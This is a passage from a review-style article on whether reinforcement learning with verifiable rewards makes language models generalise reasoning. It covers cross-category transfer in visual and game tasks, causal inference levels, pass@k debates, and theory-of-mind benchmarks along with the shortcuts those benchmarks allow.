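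### Broad and narrow training sets

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between six categories of visual tasks in *Gym-V*, a collection of 179 environments, which are programs that generate tasks and check the answers. For each category, they trained a model on all but two of its environments, then tested it on the two held-out environments from every category. The model was probably Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, which they name for their other training runs.

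Their results can separate the gains specific to a label from those that any training provides. For each category, the next table compares the gain from training on that category with the average gain from training on the other five, in percentage points.

| Test category | Before (%) | Gain from its own category | Average gain from the other five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 31.6 | 16.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
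| Puzzles | 7.5 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Geometry | 5.3 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Logic | 36.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Algorithms | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Graphs | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Training on cognition, puzzle or geometry tasks raised scores in the same category more than training on other tasks did. The choice of training tasks made little difference to logic scores, which rose slightly more after puzzle training than after logic training. No training got the model above 6 per cent on algorithms or graphs, so those tests were probably too hard to reveal any difference. Each category had only two test environments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

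Geometry training lowered the puzzle score by 3.4 points and the algorithms score by 1.1. Meng and colleagues suggest that many of their geometry tasks reward reading a quantity off the picture, an approach that fails on tasks that need step-by-step simulation. They conclude that training on a broad set of tasks transfers well, but that training on a narrow set can hurt performance on other tasks.

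The paper measures how widely a category transfers by adding up all the positive gains it produced. Cognition comes first with 33.1 points and geometry last with 17.1, but half of cognition's total is its gain on cognition itself. If we count only gains on other categories, algorithms comes first (27.8 points from 21 environments), followed by graphs (23.5 from 23), puzzles (21.7 from 23), logic (18.2 from 17), cognition (16.4 from 10) and geometry (10.5 from 8). This order roughly follows the number of environments. Categories with more environments therefore seem to transfer more widely, perhaps simply because the model practised more kinds of task, and not because some categories teach a more fundamental skill. Six categories are too few to be sure.

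Other research on visual tasks also suggests that the breadth of training matters. *Vero* (2026) reports that training on a single category often left performance in other categories unchanged or made it worse. Training Qwen2.5-VL on any category except captioning cut its score for captioning and instruction following by 15.8 to 35.5 points, and mixing all the categories removed such losses. In *Trace*, Alam (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on 64,000 examples from 1,000 visual tasks. Average scores on 24 outside benchmarks rose by 3.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the larger model improved on all 24. That is real transfer, although better general competence or better formatting would also produce a small gain on every benchmark.

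*When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that transfer between text domains depends on the direction and order of training. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 2.5 points higher on science than one trained on science alone. Training in other domains had much weaker effects on logic and puzzles, which seems to conflict with Gym-V, where training in every domain helped with logic. But the two studies use "logic" for different tasks and train different models, so we can't conclude much about logic in general from either result.

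### Can games teach reasoning?

The most recent evidence from games comes from *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a newer small model, on 100 games that show the playing field as a grid of text characters. They trained a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. Each copy then made three attempts at each of 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems. The untrained model got 56.0 per cent right, the programming copy 59.0, the mathematics copy 62.3 and the games copy 63.5.

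The copy trained on games leads the copy trained on mathematics by 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of problems but not in training, so a second training run might reverse the order. The lead also depends on the limit on answer length. The games copy was ahead when answers could run to 32,768 tokens, but the mathematics copy was ahead at limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

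Much of the improvement over the untrained model may come from finishing answers within the length limit. Before training, 22.6 per cent of the model's answers reached the limit, and after training on games only 6.5 per cent did. If half of the answers in that 16-point difference became correct simply because the model finished them, the score would rise by 8 points, more than the whole gain of 7.4. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that training on mathematics and programming also shortened answers, so this can't by itself explain why games did best. It could still explain most of the improvement that the three kinds of training share.

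They also tested the games copy outside Reasoning Gym. On recent mathematics competitions it scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 78.6 before training. On two benchmarks of software repair, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by 0.9, and both changes could be due to chance. The gains therefore transferred to other puzzles but apparently not to competition mathematics or software repair.

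On Reasoning Gym, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the copy trained on games improved by 14.7 points on ARC but only 2.7 on cognition. Both the games and the ARC puzzles consist of small grids, so the model may have become better at reading grids in text. But when Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on Reasoning Gym's own "games" category, its ARC score fell by 2.2 points. The models and lengths of training differ, but a developer clearly couldn't have predicted these results from the word "games" alone.

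### Three levels of causal question

Most categories in these tables have vague definitions. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses three labels that are defined mathematically in the theory of causal inference: association, intervention and counterfactual.

Suppose Tom sets his alarm on half of all mornings. He is on time 80 per cent of the time with the alarm and 20 per cent without it. An association question is about what we can infer from an observation. If we see that Tom is on time, the probability that he set his alarm is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent. An intervention question is about what happens when somebody changes a variable from outside. If a colleague fetches Tom and makes sure he is on time, we learn nothing about the alarm, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

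A counterfactual question combines the two. Tom was on time today, and we want to know whether he would have been on time without an alarm. There is a 20 per cent chance that he had no alarm, in which case the answer is certainly yes. There is an 80 per cent chance that he had one. In that case, if we assume that his luck with an alarm is independent of his luck without one, he would have had a 20 per cent chance of being on time without it. The total probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36 per cent.

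Lu and colleagues generated such questions about networks of ten yes-or-no variables and gave the model the whole network and all the probabilities. An answer counted as correct if it was within about 0.01 of the true value. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on questions from one level and tested them on all three levels. For comparison, they trained other copies by supervised fine-tuning to output the correct probabilities without written reasoning.

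On levels they hadn't practised, models with 7 or 32 billion parameters did better after RLVR than after fine-tuning. It also generally mattered less in larger models whether they had practised the tested level or another one. The 3-billion-parameter model did no better on unpractised levels after RLVR than after fine-tuning. It rarely got an answer right by calculating, so RLVR taught it to stop calculating and state a number.

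This is fairly good evidence of transfer between labels, and Lu and colleagues also examined what transferred. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, classify 80 answers per level before and after training. After training, the larger models more often summed out one variable at a time. If ten variables form a chain, finding the probability of the last one by brute force requires adding 512 products, while going step by step takes nine short sums. These models also made fewer errors in their derivations, such as treating an intervention as an observation.

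All three levels require such sums, which would explain why practice on one helped with another. Counterfactual questions, the hardest level, also require a second copy of the network for the imagined world. Lu and colleagues saw no model try to build one, before or after training, and describing the method in the prompt hardly changed accuracy. When they trained and tested on counterfactuals, RLVR did worse than fine-tuning at every model size. The training thus improved a skill that all three labels share, but not the additional skill that counterfactual questions require.

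Some of RLVR's advantage came from writing out the reasoning, which required no further training. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning without further training did better than the fine-tuned one that answered directly. A fairer test of RLVR's own contribution is to compare the same model before and after RLVR, reasoning in writing both times. On that test, the larger models improved substantially, except on counterfactuals.

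### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

A model that learns a good method may not use it outside the conditions of its training. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show this with a task that makes the model's method visible. The model gets the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and has to find several inputs that produce that output.

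One of their functions adds the first and last digits, drops the last digit, and replaces each resulting number with its remainder after division by 5. If the output is 424, the input has four digits. The second digit must leave remainder 2, the third must leave 4, and the sum of the first and last must leave 4. If we choose 0 as the last digit, the first can be 4, so 4240 is a solution. Choosing 1 gives 3241. Pang and Wang call this method derivation. The alternative is enumeration, or guessing whole strings and checking them. One in 125 four-digit strings is correct here, so guessing is slow but possible. For a nine-digit output, only about one string in two million is correct.

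They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions, using problems with outputs of four to six digits and two solutions. On six unseen functions of the same kind, it solved about 91 per cent of the problems and used derivation in 85 per cent of its answers. When harder problems required three to six solutions, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. The other harder tests used longer outputs, or functions that changed the length of the string, as in the example above. Derivation fell below 50 per cent on these tests, and accuracy on the length-changing functions was only 6 per cent. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it hit the length limit.

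The model had learned derivation and earned its rewards with a sound method, but it stopped using that method on harder problems, where it was most needed. If ability means success across a whole range of tasks, training had produced the ability for only part of the range. A test with unseen functions of the familiar kind would not have revealed this.

To encourage derivation, Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that have exactly one solution, such as undoing a function that reverses the string and adds 1 to each digit. These problems resemble the harder tests less, since those ask for several solutions, but guessing rarely solves them. On the length-changing functions, the share of derivation rose from 48 to 91 per cent, and accuracy improved greatly. Accuracy on the familiar problems hardly changed.

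They explain this by how much each step changes the chance of success. Suppose writing down one equation raises a model's chance of reaching a right answer from 20 to 60 per cent. That is a gain of 0.4, while ruling out one wrong guess gains almost nothing. They prove that rewarding only final answers credits steps, on average, in proportion to these gains. When a problem has only one solution, the difference between derivation and guessing is larger, and training favours derivation more strongly. A shorter length limit and extra conditions on the digits also made guessing less effective, and both led to more derivation, as this account predicts.

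However, accuracy doesn't depend only on the method a model chooses. When three quarters of the training problems had a single solution, the model used derivation even more often but got fewer answers right than with an even mixture, partly because it made arithmetic mistakes. The intervention also changed the training problems as well as the method. Pang and Wang checked whether greater variety or difficulty could explain the improvement and concluded that neither was the main cause. A more direct test would be to tell the first model to use derivation on the hard problems and see how much its accuracy recovers. If accuracy recovered fully, the model would have kept the skill and lost only the tendency to use it.

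The evidence that the better method carries over to mathematics is weak. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 35.1 per cent for the untrained model, 35.9 after the first training and 39.8 after the mixed training. But most of the last gain comes from three small competitions, and on two of them a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The other three rose by only 1.2 points on average after the mixed training. The main result also comes from one model, which Pang and Wang chose because it suited the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27 per cent on familiar problems, and Qwen3-4B reached 98 per cent after 20 steps, which left too little to study.

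### Does RLVR create ability or elicit it?

Behind these results is a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new or only elicits what they could already do. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that a benchmark has just two problems and that training changes the chances of success as follows.

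| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score when the model gets one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, however, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained one can solve only A. Training has made the model more reliable on A but eliminated its rare successes on B.

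Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison prominent. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard RLVR often raised pass@1 without raising pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it. A likely reason is that a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, which happens most often on the hardest problems. The same paper argues that a curriculum, which presents training problems in a planned order, can overcome this limit.

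The example also shows why developers should care about losses. In many uses, such as programming with automatic tests, a system can make many attempts and keep one that works, so a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt is useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the model could solve before training but not afterwards, because an average can hide these losses.

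#### What counts as out of reach?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the inference from pass@k. It reports that some problems the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training became solvable during RLVR, both in the training domain and on another benchmark. As training continued, the model stopped being able to solve other problems, so the total number it could solve could fall even while it was learning to solve new ones. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above its level before RLVR.

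The first result needs a control for luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. After failing, it would still have a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts, without any training. Some of the problems counted as newly solvable will therefore have been solved by luck, and sampling the untrained model again would show how many. The result for training on hard problems is stronger because it compares overall scores.

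Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability, because with enough attempts a model can reach a right answer without understanding the problem. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question will include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. Longer numerical answers are harder to guess, but a wrong argument can still end in the right number. So a high pass@256 before training doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

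There is also a theoretical argument for elicitation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a result that standard RLVR can't produce outputs that had zero probability at the start. But a language model gives almost every text a nonzero probability, including a correct proof that it wouldn't write in a billion attempts. If training made that proof likely, it would be odd to say that the model could already write it. The limit matters in practice because training uses a finite number of attempts, and it depends on that number and on how hard the problems are.

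Longer training might therefore overcome the limit. The same overview describes *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged RLVR, which found lasting improvements in models' ability to solve some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but no further progress on others. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports elicitation with evidence from inside models, finding that RLVR changes which outputs a model is likely to produce but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. This result covers only one kind of representation, and a model could learn a new strategy without changing it.

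#### Combining old skills

The other main reply to Yue and colleagues is that new abilities are often old ones in new combinations. Someone who can add and multiply may still have to learn to solve problems that need both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models trained on the single problems. Average accuracy was 69 per cent compared with 40 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78 compared with 58 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

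This is transfer to longer chains than the models had practised, but training may only have elicited a skill they already had. If solving a chain of three problems requires three independent successes, 40 per cent accuracy on chains corresponds to 74 per cent on each problem, and 69 per cent corresponds to 88 per cent. A moderate gain in reliability on each problem would then be enough to explain the improvement. To support the claim of a new skill, researchers would have to show that the trained models do better on chains than their accuracy on single problems predicts.

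*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the number puzzle Countdown and draws each solution as a tree. In (a + b) × (c + d), each half contains one operation, while in a − (b − (c − d)), the right half contains two and the left half none. After RLVR, models solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and used tree shapes that were new to them. They learned the balanced shapes first and stayed weak on those that lean to the right. Both expressions above have three operations, so length alone can't explain that weakness.

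*OMEGA* (2025) reports less success. Models trained on separate mathematical skills often got over 69 per cent on those skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combine them. Training brought no improvement on problems that needed both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* may have had more success because its models practised combining skills. If so, RLVR can teach models to combine skills, but developers have to include combinations in the training.

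The evidence as of late 2026 is mixed. Standard RLVR mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, and it can make them stop finding solutions they used to find only rarely. Some models have learned to solve problems they had failed hundreds of times, after long training, training on hard problems they still solved occasionally, or practice at combining skills. It remains uncertain how many of those problems the models were truly incapable of solving before the training.

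Even if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities a model already has, the greater reliability counts as a gain in ability if it extends over the range that the label covers. Elicitation alone is therefore no reason to reject the word "reasoning". The large variation in gains across task types, answer formats and difficulty levels is a better reason.

### Small open models and frontier models

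The training experiments that reported model size used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, many from the Qwen family. Larger models may behave differently. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, RLVR failed at 3 billion parameters but worked on two of three levels at 7 billion, and transfer between levels improved with size. A negative result for a small model may therefore mean only that the model couldn't yet do the task often enough to learn from its successes.

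The public evidence on frontier models comes mostly from comparing finished products. In 2025, Stojanovski and colleagues tested models on hard Reasoning Gym puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 59.5, while two leading models without special training for reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.5 and 40.3. The researchers suggest that RLVR unlocks qualitatively different capabilities. But these models come from different companies and differ in size, training text and much else, so we can't attribute the 22-point difference to RLVR. Even o3-mini's accuracy on the programming puzzles fell by 72 points between the easy and the hard settings.

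A proper test would compare one frontier model before and after RLVR, on tasks with other labels and at several levels of difficulty. Usually only the developer has both versions. Frontier models also train on many kinds of task at once. Results from Gym-V and *Vero* suggest this should help with transfer, but it makes it harder to tell which tasks caused a gain. Outsiders can still make a task gradually harder and check when the model stops using a method that works, which is the kind of failure Pang and Wang found.

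## Does reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks produce theory of mind?

Anna's story is a false-belief task. Psychologists use such tasks to test theory of mind because the right answer differs from the facts, so a test-taker who just reports where the keys are gets the question wrong.

"Where will Anna look?" is a first-order question because the answer depends on one person's belief about the world. "Where does Ben think Anna will look?" is second-order because it is about a belief about a belief, and each further person adds an order. Hi-ToM, a benchmark of program-generated stories, includes questions up to the fourth order. In one story, Olivia moves a tangerine to a blue pantry while Chloe, Oliver, Lily and Avery are in the room. Olivia leaves, then Chloe, then Oliver. Lily then moves the tangerine to a red bottle and leaves, and Avery moves it to a blue crate. The fourth-order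 question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is.

When Chloe left, the tangerine was in the blue pantry, and Lily and Avery were there to see it. So Chloe thinks that Lily thinks that Avery thinks it is there. Oliver saw Chloe leave and can work this out, so the answer is the blue pantry. The full story adds two scenes, which Chloe misses, and distractions such as Avery losing his watch.

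### Altered stories, then and now

A model can pass false-belief tasks because it has seen many similar ones. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) describes Ullman's 2023 test of this. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, passed standard tasks but failed altered versions whose changes people find trivial. Ullman concluded that it had not grasped the underlying principle.

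Newer models may have trained on Ullman's stories, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same alterations and tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini on them. All four models reason step by step before answering. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, and labels it himself. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself. Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 questions with reasoning and on 4 without.

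All the models still had trouble with two of the seven types of alteration. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is apparently on top of the suitcase, where Adu would see it as he came in. De Haan and colleagues think that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. The models would make the same mistake if they habitually gave the standard answer to any story that resembles the standard one. Adding a sentence saying that the flower is visible from the door could help tell these explanations apart, because a model that only had trouble picturing the room should then get the answer right.

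There are too few questions to rank the models, but current ones clearly handle most of the alterations that GPT-3 failed on. De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. If so, the improvement would be a case of elicitation. However, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with others on theory-of-mind tasks and finds that prolonged reasoning can lower performance on complex tasks.

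### One theory for many situations

Tests that use altered stories still check one answer at a time. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of mind should be an actual theory, meaning a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. This causal model should apply in many situations and support inferences both from mental states to actions and from actions to mental states.

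Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a character called Jason, who stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. If he dislikes apples and believes that the box holds only apples and the basket holds oranges, he should walk to the basket. If he believes that the box also holds oranges, he should choose the box because it is closer. The researchers ran all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each choice. Its predictions agreed best with a formal model of human judgement that takes beliefs, desires and effort into account.

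Next they changed the setting to a film festival. The box became a film starting in 5 minutes, the basket became a film starting in 90 minutes, and the fruits became action and romance. Every case with fruit had an exact counterpart with films. If GPT-4o applied the same theory to both, its predictions for the fruit should closely match those for the films, but they correlated only .48. The correlation was .78 when it inferred what the character believed from what he did, and .18 when it inferred what he liked.

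In the third test, which measured consistency, Muchovej and colleagues counted an inference as valid if GPT-4o, given that inference, predicted the observed action. Suppose Jason expects apples in the box and oranges in the basket, and he walks to the basket. From this, GPT-4o infers that he likes both fruits. If it also predicts that someone with those beliefs and tastes would open the box, its inference can't explain why Jason walked to the basket. GPT-4o was not fully consistent in either setting.

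The consistency test is the more convincing of the two, because it stays within one setting. Walking 50 steps takes little effort, while waiting an extra 85 minutes is a major inconvenience, so a person with a good theory of mind might also make different predictions about fruit and films. To judge a correlation of .48, we would need to know the correlation for people. The study also covers only one model, a May 2024 version, so we can't infer from it how current models would do. But the method would suit a training experiment. If training on false-belief stories improved a model's theory of mind, its forward and backward answers should become more consistent, even about fruit and films that never appeared in the training.

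### Predicting a player and playing against one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks test only what they call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. We assume that a person who can predict an opponent's next move will act on the prediction, but a language model may predict the move without acting on it.

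Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the average number of points per round by which a player falls short of the best response. Their simplest example is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always chooses rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1.

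| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that records past moves | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played hardly better than chance. In a later test, Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B its opponent's next move, and it still had a regret of 0.24. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this as a gap between knowing and doing.

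This is good evidence that a model can predict an opponent's move and still fail to act on the prediction, but it is less clear that either ability involves theory of mind. Predicting that the opponent will choose rock again only requires counting. The program in the last row of the table just counts, and it has the lowest regret although it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define theory of mind by behaviour and don't require an explicit model of other minds. On that definition, a failure may reflect poor decision-making instead of a poor understanding of others. Success in an interaction doesn't necessarily show understanding either. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* reports that language models persuaded people better than human persuaders did, and suggests that rhetorical strategies could achieve this without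 any explicit reasoning about what the other person thinks.

Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In rock, paper, scissors, its regret was only 0.07 against fixed opponents, although it correctly predicted just 64 per cent of their moves when asked. Its regret rose to 0.91 against opponents whose moves depended on its own earlier moves. In a coordination game, it did well with both kinds of player. Reasoning evidently helped the model adapt in some games, but a prediction score would have been a poor guide to which ones.

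### Two training studies with different conclusions

False-belief stories suit RLVR because a program can check the answers. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Lu group that studied causal reasoning) trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 came from Hi-ToM's story generator and covered up to third-order beliefs, and 1,200 came from ExploreToM, which searches for story structures that are difficult for language models.

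They also trained copies of each model by supervised fine-tuning on the stored answers, without written reasoning. Their best RLVR model on Hi-ToM was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that accepts very long inputs. The table shows its accuracy alongside GPT-4o's. The training did not include ToMi, an older collection of program-generated stories.

| Test | Before (%) | After RLVR (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
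|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 40.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 69.0 |
| New fourth-order questions | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 46.2 |
| ToMi | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| ExploreToM, retold in natural prose | 41.5 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 62.5 |

Some of the rise may come from better handling of the prompt and answer format. On ExploreToM's original stories, this model scored 37.3 per cent before training while the smallest model scored 60.5, a gap that is hard to explain by a difference in social understanding. The untrained and trained models also received different prompts. Still, the gain on fourth-order questions is too large to dismiss, since the training included no questions above the third order.

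Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of the seven possible combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, and the model has to judge what somebody who was away believes. For testing, they held out OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories written by a language model. Its questions cover locations and consequences, such as whether a character thinks a container has become fuller. They also held out FANToM questions that require a list of the people who know something. The table shows four of the seven combinations.

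| Trained on | Hi-ToM (%) | FANToM (%) | ExploreToM (%) | OpenToM, held out (%) | FANToM lists, held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but prompted to reason | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

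Each model improved greatly on the datasets it was trained on but showed no clear improvement on others. Across all seven combinations, OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent. With roughly 600 questions, chance alone could produce differences of that size. A true gain of two or three points could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the gains on the training datasets.

The rise on FANToM from 27 to 91.5 per cent may also involve less learning than it seems. These questions have two possible answers, so random guessing should get about half of them right if they are balanced. A score of 27 per cent suggests the untrained model was systematically choosing the wrong answer, for example by assuming that everyone knows what was said while they were away. Reversing its answers would have brought it to 73 per cent. If the model had learned who knows what, it should also have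 done better on the list questions, which are about the same conversations.

### Why did the hardest questions become the easiest?

Sarangi and Salam's results by order are the best evidence that the model learned something other than theory of mind. They trained further copies on Hi-ToM questions of particular orders, with these results:

| Orders practised | First (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) |
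|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

Before training, the model did worse on higher-order questions, as people do. After training on the first three orders, the pattern reversed. The model correctly answered 73.3 per cent of first-order questions (what Oliver thinks) and 94.2 per cent of fourth-order questions (what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks), even though it hadn't been trained on the fourth order. If it were working through the nested beliefs, each additional layer should add a chance of error, so first-order questions should be easier than fourth-order ones.

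A simple shortcut could produce this reversal. Suppose five people watch an object, then leave one at a time without returning or talking, while those who remain sometimes move it. The answer to a nested question is then always where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left. In the first scene with the tangerine, the question names Oliver, Chloe, Lily and Avery. Chloe left before the other three, when the tangerine was in the pantry, so the answer is the pantry.

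Suppose a model ignores the names and always answers with the place where the object was when the first of the five people left. If the names are chosen at random, that person will be the one named in a fifth of first-order questions, and among the four named in four-fifths of fourth-order questions. The model will therefore be right at least 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time on first- to fourth-order questions. The copy trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0, 52.5, 73.3 and 85.8 per cent. The real stories have several scenes and sometimes conversations, so the resemblance doesn't establish what the model was doing, but the calculation shows that questions with more names can be easier to guess.

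Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, inspected Hi-ToM and found a related rule, which is to answer with the object's location when the outermost person in the question (Oliver in the example) left. This rule gets 95 per cent of all questions right, and 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order questions. A model they trained on Hi-ToM also did better on the higher-order questions, and its written reasoning was incoherent.

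A rule about who left first covers only a small part of what the definition of theory of mind includes, because even the correct version would fail if Chloe phoned Oliver to ask where the tangerine was. Using the rule could still be a legitimate way to reason about beliefs, since someone who understands that people don't know what they haven't seen could derive it. But the correct version would also work on first-order questions, and the trained model still got more than a quarter of them wrong.

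### How both studies can be right

The two studies' results are largely consistent. Both held out fourth-order questions, on which Lu and colleagues' model scored 94.5 per cent and Sarangi and Salam's scored 94.2. Lu and colleagues also tested questions of a higher order from the same generator, and ToMi, another program-generated dataset in which people enter rooms, move things and leave. Sarangi and Salam instead tested stories written in a different way and questions in a different format. The training transferred to Lu and colleagues' additional tests, which were similar to the training tasks, but not to Sarangi and Salam's, which were less similar.

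Zhong and colleagues' audit of eight datasets supports this explanation. They asked a language model to propose shortcuts, such as naming the last place mentioned, then turned each one into a program and checked how often it was right. They flagged a dataset if a shortcut beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as the length of an option predicted the answer too well. They flagged Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM, but not OpenToM. The flagged datasets include every theory-of-mind dataset that Lu and colleagues used and all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on. Gains from shortcuts would therefore show up in all of Lu and colleagues' theory-of-mind tests and disappear on OpenToM.

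Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that the benchmarks require reasoning about minds. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 23.8 to 85.8 per cent on fourth-order questions, well above GPT-4o's score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score while its answers became 88 per cent shorter, and the models of up to 3 billion parameters generally stopped writing out useful reasoning. Fine-tuning the models to give answers without any reasoning worked as well as RLVR.

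They make a stronger claim for the 7-billion-parameter models, which they think learned to track beliefs explicitly. As evidence, they gave the reasoning from one of these models to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5 to 91.8 per cent. Accuracy was still 77.3 per cent when they removed the last sentence of the reasoning, which often states the answer. So the reasoning contains useful information, but the answer may also appear earlier in it, and reasoning that followed a shortcut step by step would help GPT-4o-mini just as much. A better test would give the trained model stories in which the shortcut and the beliefs lead to different answers.

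### Training on stories without a known shortcut

If shortcuts explain the failure to transfer, better training data should improve transfer. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on datasets that had passed their audit. Training on OpenToM raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on new OpenToM questions from 46.4 per cent to 89.1 per cent with RLVR and 83.1 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. A model of this size can therefore learn to answer OpenToM questions, even though training on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM hardly improved OpenToM performance in Sarangi and Salam's experiment.

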